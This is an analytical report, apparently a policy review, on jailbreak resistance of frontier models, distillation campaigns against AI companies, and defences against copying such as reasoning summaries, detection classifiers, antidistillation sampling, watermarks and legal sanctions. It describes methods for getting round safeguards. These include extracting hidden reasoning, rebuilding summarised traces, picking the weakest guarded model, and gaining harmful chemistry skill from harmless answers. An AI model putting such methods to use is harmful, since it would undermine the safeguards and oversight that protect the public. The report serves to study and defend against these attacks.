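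There is less evidence on Moonshot's models. In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that covered ability and political censorship but not jailbreaks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the UK AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. The evaluators had switched off the American models' classifiers to measure their full ability, so the results don't compare safeguards. They do show that K3 was less capable, completing an average of 17 of the network attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

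### Weak safeguards are poor evidence of distillation

F5 Labs (2026), the research group of a security company, ranks models every month on both ability and resistance to attack. Its August ranking covered 31 models:

| Model | Weights | Rank for ability | Rank for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | 3 | 31 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 4 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open | 6 | 28 |
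| MiniMax-M3 | open | 9 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 10 | 22 |

A security company's ranking depends on which attacks it chooses and how it weights them. Still, a model's place in this ranking doesn't match how much distillation its developer is accused of. MiniMax, which Anthropic blamed for by far the largest of the February campaigns, has the safest of the four Chinese models in the table. Grok 4.5, the least safe model in the table, comes from an American developer that US agencies describe as a victim of distillation. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, an open-weight model, came fifth for security, almost level with Claude Opus 5.

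The developer's own effort explains these differences better, and Davies credits such effort for most of the progress against jailbreaks. Chinese developers can also train restrictions into their models when they want to. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but much less so in English, a pattern Moonshot is unlikely to have copied from an American chatbot.

A model can have weak safeguards without distillation, and a distilled model can have fairly good ones. Even if a distilled model is easy to jailbreak, distillation may not be the cause. To find out, researchers would need the version of the model from just before the developer trained it on the copied answers, and no accused company has released one.

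### Harmful ability from harmless answers

Distillation could still be dangerous even if the copy refused harmful requests well. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers can make it better at harmful tasks. In hazardous chemistry, this closed about 40% of the gap in ability between the open-weight model and a leading model without safeguards.

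The result covers one field, leaves more than half of the gap open, and measures how well a model performs on test tasks, not whether a person could carry them out. But it shows a limit of any safeguard that checks one answer at a time. Here the classifier correctly passes each answer, because none would help someone cause harm by itself. The harm comes from what a second model learns from many answers together, on a computer that the first company can't see.

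Making the classifier more accurate therefore doesn't help, and making it stricter would block harmless answers that students and chemists need. This is harder to detect than task splitting, where a monitor that saw all the pieces could recognise the forbidden answer they add up to. Harmless answers used for training may not contain the forbidden answer at all, even taken together. A company that wants to prevent this has to look at who is collecting its answers, how many they collect and what they are likely to do with them.

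## Defences against copying, and how well they work

Customers pay for a chatbot's answers, so its owner can't prevent copying by withholding them. The owner can instead make the answers less informative, look for people who collect them in bulk, spoil what those people receive, or mark the text so that a copy of the chatbot can be recognised later. Each of these defences makes the service somewhat worse for honest customers.

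### Hiding probabilities and reasoning

The simplest information for a provider to withhold is the probability its model assigns to each word. OpenAI and Google restricted what their APIs return after Carlini and colleagues used these probabilities to recover part of a model. The restrictions took a useful tool from developers who used the probabilities to judge a model's confidence. DeepSeek's small reasoning models did well after training on R1's text alone, so hiding the probabilities makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

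Reasoning traces matter more for distillation. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model learned to operate websites by imitating a stronger model. The student completed 41.5% of the test tasks when its training data included the teacher's visible reasoning, and 33.6% without it. Cutting each passage of reasoning to 500 or 250 characters was worse than removing it (31.0% and 26.8%), perhaps because the student learned to break off mid-thought. Giving the teacher a larger thinking budget lowered the student's score to 24.4%. The researchers suspect the teacher then did more of its thinking internally and wrote down only a summary.

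Anthropic has shown customers summaries of its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's own document, describes a second measure for Claude Fable 5. When Fable works as an agent, it writes short passages between its actions, and a smaller model now rewrites those of 50 to 500 tokens as shorter paraphrases. Anthropic tested both measures by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. The measures clearly reduced the models' gains in agentic coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

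An imitator can get around these defences by having another model generate plausible reasoning to fill in what the summary leaves out. *TraceForge* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, Trace Inversion, which generates reasoning from a question, its answer and, optionally, a summary. Students trained on the generated traces did better than those trained on answers alone, and in some settings better than those trained on the original traces, though the generated traces worked less well for programming. TraceForge trains its generator on traces from the student's own model family, so that the reasoning suits the student.

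Summaries protect even less if the imitator keeps training the student after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies measured students straight after distillation, whereas a serious developer would go on to reinforcement learning. They compared the options on three mathematics tests, and the table gives the average accuracy for each.

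| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |

Javaheri and colleagues tested summaries as a defence using an open teacher model whose full traces they could read. One model condensed the traces, and a small, weak model expanded the summaries back into traces. The Llama student learned less from the rebuilt traces than from the originals, but after reinforcement learning the two versions performed essentially the same on the two harder tests. Results were similar when the researchers compared the summaries that customers get from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini with full traces they had extracted from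 both models.

The student models in these experiments were small, and all the tasks were in mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning can correct what a student learned from a poor trace. Summaries may give more protection in subjects without checkable answers. However, the coding and hacking tests in which Anthropic saw a clear benefit mostly have checkable answers, and there is no mention in the published accounts of reinforcement learning afterwards.

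Attackers have also extracted some hidden reasoning in full. Claude returns an encrypted reference to its reasoning trace so that it can continue from the trace later, and Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had got Claude to turn these references back into text. Another developer tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. In response, Anthropic stopped new API accounts in Fable 5.1 from altering what comes before Claude's reasoning in a conversation, because attackers commonly did this to make the model reveal its reasoning.

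These defences also hide some of what the model is doing from honest users. Someone supervising an agent would like to know, for example, why it is about to delete a file. In a forum post, *Fable 5 as an agent*, a developer complained that only the text at the end of each turn is certain to be the model's own wording, and that customers can't opt out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) supports measures against distillation but considers this loss of visibility a drawback. Summaries can benefit customers in one way, by keeping passwords and other secrets in the reasoning from leaking.

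### Recognising distillation traffic

Requests made for distillation usually have innocent uses too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of asking a model to grade an answer and explain its criteria in full. A lecturer or a developer building a reward model might send that request, and a provider couldn't tell which from the request alone.

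A provider can learn more from thousands of requests than from one because it can look for coincidences among them. Suppose that one honest account in 1,000 uses a particular prompt template on a given day. The chance that three unrelated accounts all use it is one in a billion, so if three accounts that share a payment card all use it, they are almost certainly related. They could still belong to three employees of a company that built the template into its software, so false names and disguised locations are better evidence of a copying campaign than repetition alone.

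Anthropic looks for very large volumes of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and subjects that are especially valuable for training. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI suggest comparing what each subscriber pays with how much they use, and watching for new accounts that run at their usage limit from the start or handle as much traffic as a large company. They also want model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to pool their records, since a campaign spread over all three may look small to each one. Pooling could reveal more campaigns, but it also passes information about innocent customers between companies.

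Most of these signals fail when a company relays its own customers' conversations. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. That is fewer than six requests per account per day on average, and they came from real people with varied problems. Anthropic could still look for links between the accounts, but no individual account's traffic would have stood out by volume or subject.

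Buying conversations is even harder to detect. SenseTime's training data included exchanges with Claude that intermediaries had recorded and sold. The people who had those conversations wanted the answers for themselves, so the traffic looked ordinary. MiniMax went further and used a shell company to set up its own resale service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A model's owner can only respond by going after the resellers. Anthropic now tries to trace whole networks to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time, and can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts.

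Detection also has to be fast. The August risk report treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack, provided they bring a real improvement in a high-risk ability. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba could have collected 10,000 transcripts in about 50 minutes, if each took ten exchanges. Javaheri and colleagues conclude from the public reports that companies mostly recognise campaigns in hindsight. Closing the accounts at that point still limits how much data the imitator gets, which matters for broad skills that need a lot of it.

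### The distillation classifier in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's classifiers screen for distillation as well as hacking and biology, and they refuse flagged requests or pass them to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. Users can see these interventions, according to the system card quoted in Willison (2026). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no requests passed to a weaker model. That figure covers all three kinds of classifier, so by this estimate the distillation classifier passed on requests in at most about 5% of sessions.

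A handover harms a wrongly flagged customer less than a refusal or a ban, because the customer still gets a good answer, but so does an imitator. Zhipu was collecting reasoning from Opus 4.8 itself in June 2026, and the experiment with command-line agents showed that weaker teachers can produce better students. The classifier therefore keeps some of Fable's best work out of the training data but does not stop the collection. Because the handover is visible, the imitator can also discard those answers or rephrase the request.

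The classifiers also interfere with legitimate use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's help page, text the user didn't write, such as a file or a search result, can also trigger a block.

The clearest success came from a classifier meant to prevent hacking rather than copying. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but the safeguards spoiled the attempt and Zhipu gave up. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model specifically because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Blocking a whole subject works against copying because the company doesn't have to tell imitators from customers. But customers lose access to the subject too, which few companies would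 accept for ordinary programming.

### Answers that are bad to learn from

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed leaving reasoning traces visible but making them poor training material. The owner can't know which student model an imitator will train, so it uses a small proxy model of its own as a stand-in. It picks a task and measures the proxy's loss on it, a number that rises as performance gets worse. Training the proxy on any one token would change its weights slightly. The owner wants its chatbot, the teacher, to favour tokens for which that change would raise the loss.

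Trying this out for every possible token would take far too long. Savani and colleagues therefore calculate, just once, the direction in which a change to the proxy's weights would raise the loss fastest, and make a second copy of the proxy moved a tiny distance ε in that direction. They then score each candidate token v by comparing the two:

Δ(v) = [log p_worse(v) − log p_proxy(v)] / ε

If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would tend to push a student towards the worsened copy. The teacher chooses its next token with a probability proportional to:

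exp(log p_teacher(v) / T + λΔ(v))

T is the temperature, and λ sets the weight given to harming the student relative to the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that T is 1 and the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If λΔ is 1 for the second token and 0 for the others, the second rises to 54% and the first falls to 40%. Tokens with very low teacher probabilities stay unlikely, so the text should still make sense. The method adds two runs of the small proxy per token.

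In the main experiment, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the proxy was a Qwen model and the student was a Llama model, so the method had to work on an unfamiliar student. The teacher could still solve 70% of the mathematics problems while producing traces that made the student worse. Raising the teacher's temperature instead, until its traces did as much damage, reduced its accuracy to 20%.

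Even so, the loss to honest users is large. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the teacher loses about 20% of its accuracy and the student about 40%. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative loss would be too much for a commercial product. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) adds that accuracy does not measure all of this loss, because a trace can end in the right answer and still be awkward or useless to read.

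*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) avoids part of this trade-off by rewriting the trace after the teacher produces it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, students trained on the rewritten traces scored about 10%, close to random guessing. The teacher's measured accuracy rose, whereas antidistillation sampling lowered it on the same kind of test. The result is promising, but an imitator who recognises the rewriting can discard those traces and train on the answers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) accounts for this by altering only a few influential passages. The three agencies say that Chinese developers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

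Javaheri and colleagues also tested antidistillation sampling followed by reinforcement learning. At settings where the teacher lost 10% and 30% of its accuracy, the sampling harmed the student at first, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap with a student trained on normal traces. The harm lasted only at a setting where the teacher lost 86%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the student was the smallest Qwen model in the table above. Normal distillation had improved its final average by only 1.3 percentage points over reinforcement learning alone, so there was very little benefit for the defence to remove. For the Llama student used to test summaries, the improvement was 6.2 points, which makes that result more convincing.

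### Altering answers in secret

Altering every customer's answers would be expensive, so the NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter them subtly for suspected distillers only. The argument for secrecy is strong if one considers only the imitator, because a developer that notices a block switches to another account, while one that doesn't notice altered answers may spend weeks training on bad data.

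TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that wrongly flagged customers would also get worse answers without knowing it. There could be many such customers. If 1,000 of a million accounts belonged to distillers, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would flag 900 distillers and 999 honest customers. A customer who is refused can complain or go elsewhere, but one who gets a subtly wrong calculation may use it.

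Under the advisory, companies would inform legitimate researchers, according to TNW. That helps only researchers the company can identify as legitimate, who are the least likely to be wrongly suspected anyway. Making an answer less instructive, for example by shortening an explanation, would harm a wrongly flagged customer much less than making it less accurate. The advice would be easier to defend if it were limited to making answers less instructive.

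When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed a safeguard that would covertly change the prompt or the model's internal activity to make the model less effective at some work on developing frontier AI models. The safeguard was separate from the distillation classifier, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Customers objected, and WinBuzzer (2026) reported within days that Anthropic had apologised and made the safeguard visible. One objection was that people who test or compare models could mistake hidden weakening for the model's normal behaviour and unknowingly publish wrong results.

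### Watermarks and fingerprints

An owner that can't stop copying may still want to prove it. A common kind of watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves at every step, depending on the preceding words, and makes the model slightly favour one half, the "green" words. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count. In n words of unmarked text, about half should be green, and the excess has a standard score of:

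z = (green words − n/2) / √(n/4)

In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the same preference, which they called radioactivity. If a student's text were 51% green, the score for 1,000 words would be 0.6, which is indistinguishable from chance. The score for 100,000 words would be 6.3, which would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests. When they had a suspect model's weights, they could detect the training with a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000, even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

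Fingerprinting methods try to leave a mark that students learn more easily. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, published by Xu and colleagues in 2026, adapts the proxy model from antidistillation sampling to choose words that leave a detectable trace in the student instead of harming it. The false-alarm rate again depends on the tester's threshold. A stricter threshold leads to fewer false accusations but misses more of the students that learned from only a little marked text.

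Rewording weakens these watermarks, and Javaheri and colleagues list Xu's method among those tested only immediately after distillation. Imitators already clean the text they collect. Zhipu cleaned 770,609 exchanges in ten days, but it used Claude to do so, and a watermark in Claude's output would have marked the text again. A developer that cleaned its data with its own model would avoid this.

Even with a low false-alarm rate, the test shows only whether a model learned from marked text, not how the developer got that text, which could have come from web pages or a reseller. To prove that a company ran a campaign, the owner would still need account records. Together, the records and the watermark would be much stronger evidence, since the records show who collected the answers and the watermark shows that the answers reached a finished model.

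### Prevention, delay and proof

Only withholding a model from the public seems to have prevented distillation. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected users can reach. But restricted access can still leak, as it did in April 2026, when contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to rud.is. For models on general sale, blocking a subject can keep the most sensitive answers out of a copy, but Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment shows that a copy can still learn some of the blocked material from harmless answers.

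Summaries, account bans and handovers to weaker models delay copying and make it more expensive. They are probably most useful against small imitators, who can't afford thousands of accounts or much reinforcement learning. They probably also help most in the first months after a release, when a rival would gain most from the new model's answers. Altered outputs might delay copying too, but no published test has shown that they do lasting harm to a well-trained student model without making the service worse than customers would accept. Watermarks and fingerprints slow an imitator only if the prospect of proof deters it, which depends on what a court or government would do with the evidence.

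## What remains of misuse control: access, law and standards

A company can make its own chatbot harder to jailbreak and harder to copy, but it can't do this for anyone else's. Someone who wants help with a crime needs only the cheapest model that is good enough. Timm and colleagues warn that if one model refuses to help terrorists, they "could potentially shop around" for another that will.

### The weakest capable model

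If k is the ability a task requires, the price an attacker pays for help with it is:

cost(k) = the lowest jailbreak cost among models with ability of at least k

Suppose that there are three models, with abilities on a scale from 0 to 100 and invented prices:

| Model | Ability | Cost of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A, closed and well guarded | 90 | $20,000 |
| B, closed and poorly guarded | 70 | $300 |
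| C, open-weight | 50 | $0 |

Help with a task that needs an ability of 40 costs nothing, because C can do it and anyone can remove C's refusals. Help with a task that needs 60 costs $300, and help with one that needs 80 costs $20,000. If A's owner doubles the cost of jailbreaking A, only the hardest of these tasks becomes more expensive. If B's owner raises the cost of jailbreaking B from $300 to $5,000, the middle task becomes almost 17 times as expensive, even though B is less capable than A.

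Now suppose a rival distils A and publishes an open-weight copy with an ability of 82, six months after A's release. Help with the hardest task then costs nothing, so A's safeguards protected against it for only six months. If the rival would have needed 12 months to build such a model without A's answers, distillation removed six months of protection. Defences that delayed the copy until the ninth month would restore three of those months. Even a weaker copy, with an ability of 75, would undermine misuse control by cutting the price of the middle task from $300 to nothing, though the hardest would still cost $20,000.

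Real products partly fit this picture. Grok 4.5 is much like B, since it ranked near the top for ability in F5 Labs' comparison but was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's. For some tasks, strengthening only one product would have achieved little, since GAO got attack plans from all four platforms in spring 2026. In biology, however, FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak in any of the four companies' models.

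The argument is also weaker for tasks that only the best models can do, such as the simulated network attack, in which Kimi K3 on average fell well short of the best American models. The American lead may not last. SCSP cites a later comparison on Epoch AI's index in which Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

The formula assumes that attackers know which model is weakest and will switch to it. The person whose account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge killings was using ChatGPT, although DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak at the time. A novice may not know that, or may give up after a few refusals. Making a model harder to jailbreak can therefore stop some people even when an easier one is available.

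Monitoring adds a risk of detection that the formula leaves out. If a project takes 50 requests and each independently has a 5% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A reusable jailbreak may hide all 50 requests in the same way, which would make that figure too high. Monitoring stops working once the attacker moves to an open-weight copy.

The best reply to the argument comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which says that even a temporary delay gives defenders time to prepare. How much a six-month delay helps depends mostly on whether software companies use it to find and fix flaws.

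### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic reserves Mythos 5 for vetted organisations, which can use its hacking abilities to find flaws in their own systems before attackers have a comparable tool. The Center for AI Safety reports that on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI similarly offered GPT-5.6 only to a "small group of trusted partners" and postponed the wider release. The government was reportedly worried about hacking, as it had been when it restricted Fable 5 two weeks earlier. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default".

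A staged release lengthens the defenders' head start if outsiders can't begin copying the model before its public launch. If the owner of model A had given defenders access a month before launch, they would have had seven months before the copy appeared instead of six.

Restricted versions can also reduce the harm that safeguards do to legitimate research. A virologist whose questions Fable 5 passes to a weaker model could, in principle, get access to a version with looser biology safeguards. But the company has to decide whom to trust, and a large laboratory with its own biosafety office can prove its purpose more easily than a graduate student or a small company abroad. Vetting therefore tends to favour people who already have resources. It also gives a few AI companies considerable influence over who can study dangerous subjects with the best tools.

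### Identity checks and stored conversations

Vetting works only if a company knows who its customers are. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API, and it let each document verify only one organisation every 90 days. This rule does little to stop a person with a clean record and a harmful aim, because an identity document doesn't reveal intent, but it is more useful against networks that need thousands of accounts.

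Suppose a stolen or rented identity costs $20. Verifying the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's first report would then have cost $480,000, as much as the answers would have cost at the list price assumed earlier. That would double the price of a campaign, and each ban would destroy an account the operators had paid to verify, but a well-funded developer could still afford it.

To link requests, the company must also keep them. If it deletes conversations after a few days, it cannot connect the first and last steps of a project that takes months. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and employers' secrets. The longer a company stores these conversations, and the more firmly it ties them to users' real identities, the more damage a leak or an overbroad government demand can do. Some users, such as dissidents and journalists' sources, also have good reasons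 to stay anonymous.

A company can limit the loss of privacy by asking for documents only when an account wants a restricted ability or behaves suspiciously, and by keeping only flagged conversations for longer. This protects most customers' privacy, but it can miss attackers whose requests look ordinary. Both attackers and the users who care most about privacy can move to an open-weight model on their own computers.

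### The American framework

The main federal policy on releasing powerful models is voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he had rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

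This part of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to restrict Fable 5. A developer can therefore decline the voluntary review, but the government can still effectively take its product off the market.

The administration completed the detailed framework in August. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. These restrictions would protect the weights from theft but might slow the company's own safety testing.

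CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. The secrecy lent support to a common objection to safety rules, that large companies use them to keep out smaller ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release. The White House had shown it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Fortune (2026) reports that some developers of open models fear losing customers to closed models that appear to have government approval, even though the government excluded open models from the review.

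There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since attackers could learn from a published test which abilities to look for, and developers could train their models to pass it. That reason doesn't apply to the rules about which models qualify or how a company enters the process. Publishing those rules would remove much of the selected companies' advantage.

CAISI also tests models for the government. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Voluntary tests can find weaknesses, but they can't make a company fix them. Two months after the announcement, xAI's Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's comparison.

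OpenAI has proposed going further, by turning recent and pending laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal rules that would override state rules, and by strengthening CAISI, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A national standard could raise the safeguards on the weakest American model, which the weakest-model argument implies is needed. It could also stop states from setting stricter standards, and the companies subject to it would have a strong interest in how strict it is.

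### Europe's binding rules

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a compulsory minimum. Its duties have applied to providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The United States has no public standard for such reports, as Axios noted in *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

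The Act requires providers to test for jailbreaks. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on assessing risks and safeguards, and xAI signed its safety chapter in 2025. Neither sets a minimum difficulty for jailbreaking like FAR.AI's, so the Commission has to judge case by case whether a company has done enough.

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One can estimate the total as:

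operations ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users, but it must first identify the model and justify the designation. A threshold based on computing power is a poor match for distillation, which gives a model abilities without the computing power otherwise needed to develop them.

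Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, but it has no practical way to delete copies that people have already downloaded.

### Whether copying answers is illegal

American companies mostly describe distillation campaigns as breaches of contract. In February 2026 Anthropic said the Chinese developers had violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, but it announced no lawsuits (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Anthropic closed the accounts it knew about and urged the US government to tighten export controls.

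A contract binds only the people who agree to it. The customer who opens an account accepts the terms, but a developer that later buys the transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted them. The chatbot's owner also has to show what it lost, which is difficult when nobody knows how much the transcripts improved the developer's model.

Copyright would bind even people who never agreed to a company's terms. In the United States, however, it protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in a case about a computer-made picture. An answer that a chatbot wrote alone therefore probably has no copyright. A customer may hold rights in text they contributed or substantially edited, but that doesn't help the chatbot's owner. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also assign to the customer any rights the company has in the output, though they forbid using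 the output to build a competing model.

The lack of copyright can weaken a contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's lawsuit against Bright Data for copying public posts, partly because X was trying to control copying in ways that conflicted with copyright law. Anthropic or OpenAI would have a stronger case than X, because a chatbot's answers are not public posts and its customers accept terms. But they would still have to explain why a contract should give them control over text that copyright law does not protect.

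Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Federal law allows reverse engineering, which means working out a secret from a lawfully obtained product, but it forbids acquiring a secret by misrepresentation. A company that sells its answers to millions of people would struggle to show that each answer is a secret, but it might have a stronger claim over the whole collection. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of quotes from a secret insurance database could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

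The best trade secret claim probably concerns the reasoning traces that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold. Both companies say outsiders manipulated their models into revealing the traces. A court would still have to decide whether tricking a chatbot counts as improper means when the attacker only types text into a working account.

The main American law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not broken the Act by searching a database for money, because he was entitled to use that database. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who uses Claude's answers for a forbidden purpose probably doesn't break the Act. Someone who uses a stolen API key has a much weaker defence. So does someone who returns under a false name after a ban, since an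 appeals court held in 2016 that a company had broken the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

President Trump's June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecutions under this Act and the laws on identity and wire fraud. But it targets people who use AI to break into computers and doesn't mention training a model on another model's answers.

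Even a strong claim is hard to enforce against a company in China. The model's owner has to link resellers and false names to the company, and much of the evidence is on computers that an American court can't search. If the owner wins, it still needs assets in the United States to seize or a foreign court willing to help. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, concludes that existing laws on computer misuse and trade secrets are probably not enough against organised campaigns with state connections.

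### Sanctions and chips

The US government has therefore considered penalties that don't depend on a lawsuit. In his April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The Next Web notes that the memo was a policy statement and announced no sanctions. ASIS International quotes the memo's claim that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. The experiments on copied models suggest that safeguards are often lost in copying even when nobody deliberately removes them.

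A bill in Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would go further. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, officials would have 180 days to identify the foreign companies behind distillation attacks and the networks that supply their accounts. They would publish a list and decide whether to add the companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The president could also choose to freeze their property.

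The bill's annual assessments would have to examine how much each developer depends on distillation, which the public evidence doesn't show. A House committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April, and The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* lists the votes in the full House and Senate as pending. In July the Center for Data Innovation was still asking Congress to amend the bill, partly because its definition of model extraction relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Because companies write those terms and can change them, a broad definition would let an American company influence which of its foreign competitors' actions could lead to sanctions.

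Just Security supports sanctions but acknowledges they would burden American cloud providers and companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. It also cites an analysis suggesting that Chinese developers pass abilities to one another through published methods and open weights, so penalties on a few companies would miss much of the spread. American developers share little information about distillation because they are unsure what competition law allows. Guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could resolve that uncertainty faster than a new law.

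The administration has been slow to use the powers it already has. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that the administration had still not listed any company over distillation by mid-October.

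CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a US Commerce Department rule, announced on 16 November, that is meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters and data centres must check who owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and gives companies with pending or ongoing sales 90 days to obtain them.

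Chip controls and defences against copying reinforce each other. A developer needs computing power to train on the answers it has collected, and more for the reinforcement learning that can repair the effects of poor training data. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argued in the spring that the government should address chip controls and defences against copying together.

There are signs that combining safeguards against distillation with chip controls is working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its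 major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

This is more direct evidence than benchmark comparisons because it concerns a particular model and cause. But it comes from anonymous sources, and developers miss release dates for many reasons. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, based on an older and smaller model, and said it matched models three or four times its size. If that is right, delaying a flagship model does not necessarily delay what users can do by the same amount.

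### Open weights

The weakest-model argument is hardest to answer when the weakest capable model is open-weight, because any control then has to come before release or from outside the model.

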